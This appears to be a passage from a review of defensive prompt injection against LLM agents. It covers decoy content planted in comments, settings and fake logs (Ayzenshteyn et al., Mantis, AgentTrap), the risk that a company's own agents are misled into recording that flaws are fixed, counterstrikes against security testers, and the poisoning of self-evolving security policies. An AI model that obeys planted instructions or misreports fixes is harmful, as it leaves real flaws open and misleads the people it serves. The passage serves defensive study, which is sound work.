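A defender can't be sure that only attackers will read the planted content. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues place it where people are unlikely to notice it, such as web page comments, unused settings and fake log entries. This protects human users, but a company's own agents may read all of those places. If a fake log entry leads a maintenance agent to record that every known flaw is fixed, the agent may leave a real flaw open for the next attacker.

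The company's agent is probably more at risk of lasting damage than the attacker's. The company's agent works on the same systems every day, saves what it learns about them and has good reason to trust internal documents. The company wants its agent to keep its notes, while an attacker can wipe an agent's notes after a single visit.

Mantis limits this risk by sending its instruction only after someone has broken into a decoy. Ordinary users and most maintenance agents would never see it, but an agent hired to test the company's security might. A counterstrike would then give the defender control of an innocent company's machine. AgentTrap puts its decoys at web addresses that ordinary users have no reason to visit. Wang, Yu and Sun still plan to measure how much AgentTrap interferes with legitimate users.

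A company could give its own agents a list of the decoys, so that they ignore the planted content and never save it. An attacker who obtained the list could avoid every decoy, so the company would have to keep it away from the systems that the decoys protect.

Security agents that learn from attacks carry a related risk. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a defending agent that observed a real attack and wrote a new rule in response. The rule blocked the original attack but also caused a lasting loss of availability. The attacker only had to provoke the agent into adopting a harmful rule, and nobody wrote anything false into its memory.
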